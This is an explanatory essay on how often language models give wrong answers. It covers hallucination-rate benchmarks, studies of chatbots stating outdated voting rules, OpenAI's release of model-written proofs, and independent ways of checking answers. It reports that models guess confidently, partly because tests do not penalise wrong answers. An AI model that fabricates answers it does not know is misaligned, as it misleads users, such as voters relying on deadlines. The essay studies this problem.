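hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. The table gives results from November 2025. The last column and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are derived from the published figures.

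| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers much more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as either model, but also gave far fewer wrong answers.

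Models have since learned much more. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best accuracy on a revised version of the test, at 79%, according to Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it. Some models also guess far less. Artificial Analysis gives a hallucination rate of 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, compared with 81% for GPT-5 on the original version of the test.

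To illustrate this difference, suppose two chatbots each know the record flow at 140 of a river agency's 200 gauges. If the first guesses wrongly on 81% of the other 60, it will give about 49 false figures, or about one in four of all the figures it gives. If the second guesses wrongly on 4%, it will give about two, or roughly one in 70. Staff can't tell from a single answer whether the first chatbot knows that gauge, whereas the second usually declines to answer when it doesn't know.

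A rainfall-runoff model computes a flow for any rainfall, so the hydrologist has to check separately whether the result is an extrapolation. A language model can decline to answer, which also lets it make fewer errors than the lower bound set by facts seen only once in training. Whether it declines depends partly on how its developers trained it. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes much of the guessing to tests that don't penalise wrong answers.

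Very small models show that a lack of knowledge doesn't force a model to guess. MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest on a leaderboard published by Artificial Analysis in 2026. A low rate alone is a weak recommendation, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The test's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 in 2025.

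The rates also cover different questions. A model that can answer 79% of the questions correctly has only the hardest fifth left to guess at, while a weaker model's rate includes many easier questions. Some wrong answers may not be guesses, since a model can confidently repeat a mistake that its training data support.

Companies also call their own figures hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company revised to 2% later the same day. The figure for the previous model also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows which questions the company used and what the denominator was.

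### Voting rules that have changed

AI systems can give wrong answers even on subjects their training data covers well, and questions about how to vote are a useful example. Official pages, news articles and voter guides cover the subject thoroughly, but legislatures and courts keep changing the rules.

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used verbatim, so they resemble what people type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate factual claim, and that 5.9% could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required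 step. Such faults appeared in about a third of Claude's voting answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

That total combines answers that gave old rules with answers that invented them, but an earlier test counted the two separately. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 questions for each of ten states, with web search on. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. They chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed, so the outdated share is probably higher than it would be nationwide.

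The outdated answers usually described a rule that had once been correct:

- In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope isn't enough to reject a postal ballot. Every model gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both.
- In Arizona, voters used to have five business days after some elections to fix a signature problem. For 2026 they have five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old deadline.
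- In Minnesota, the witness for an absentee ballot used to have to be a registered voter in the state or a notary. Since a change in 2024, any adult US citizen can do it, but models often repeated the old requirement.

A distance check on these questions would have found nothing unusual, just as a check on rainfall can't show that a town has paved half the valley. Asking another model wouldn't have helped much either, since most or all of the models made the same mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that, in Arizona's case, up-to-date pages were hard to find.

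Retrieval can correct such errors because the new rule exists in writing. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. But a search can return an old page, and the number and type of sources had no clear link with accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models, at 89% and 84% in English. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources, almost all from government, while Gemini cited the most, with 38% from government.

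A more specific question also helped. Utah asks postal voters for four identifying digits, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception, compared with 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting. But a voter who had never heard of the digits would have had no reason to ask about them.

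Results for one product may not hold for long, or for every way of using it. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. The news site CyberScoop describes another study in which Google's AI summarized answers to election questions in a private browsing window in one round of testing but gave only links in a later round, another example of a company choosing when its product should answer.

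### New proofs in mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Nobody had published these results, so the model couldn't have copied them from its training corpus. The corpus still supported them, because the model could have learned the definitions and methods there, and a valid proof is a chain of inferences from those. The results are probably the best evidence so far that a language model can be right far outside what anyone has written.

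OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because they contained errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of the total, but it isn't an error rate because it counts only errors found in one day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

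The release also shows how much a judgment of the model depends on which problems are counted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them. A reader could conclude from the manuscripts alone that the model hardly ever failed, or from the other 3,600 or so problems alone that it couldn't do research. Neither group shows how likely the model is to solve the next problem, and the 9% also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000.

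The low success rate matters much less to users of the proofs than whether they can recognise a correct one. One way to check a proof is to write it as code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but nobody needs to know how close the problem was to the training data, how confident the model was, or whether another model agrees.

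### Checking the answer instead of the domain

An independent check of the answer can therefore replace knowledge of the model's applicability domain. Some checks need no special software. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, in effect, that no fifth power is the sum of just four others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, whether the numbers came from a systematic search, a language model or a lucky guess.

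The check has to be stricter when the model is wrong more often. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows how it would sort 1,000 answers.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 800 | 90 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10 | about 46 |
| Wrong share of what passes | about 1% | about 34% |

A check that is good enough for familiar questions can be poor for hard new ones. Proof checkers work well on unsolved problems because they accept almost no invalid proofs. Testing a program on sample inputs is a weaker check, because the program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. The user still has to judge whether the samples cover the cases that matter, which is the same problem as judging whether an answer is an extrapolation.

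Users can check a recorded fact by looking it up. A voter can compare a chatbot's deadline with the one on the state election office's website, and an agency can compare a peak flow with its own table. This works only if a reliable record exists and the user can get to it. If the only measurement of a flood was in a notebook that someone threw away, neither the chatbot nor the user can recover it.

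Other answers can't be checked when the user needs them. A forecast of record heat can later be checked against the temperature, but people need the warning before then. No one can yet measure the climate of 2100, or ever measure how high last decade's flood would have been with 50% more rain. Questions of judgement, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, may never have an agreed answer. In all these cases, users have to judge how closely the question resembles ones the model has answered correctly.
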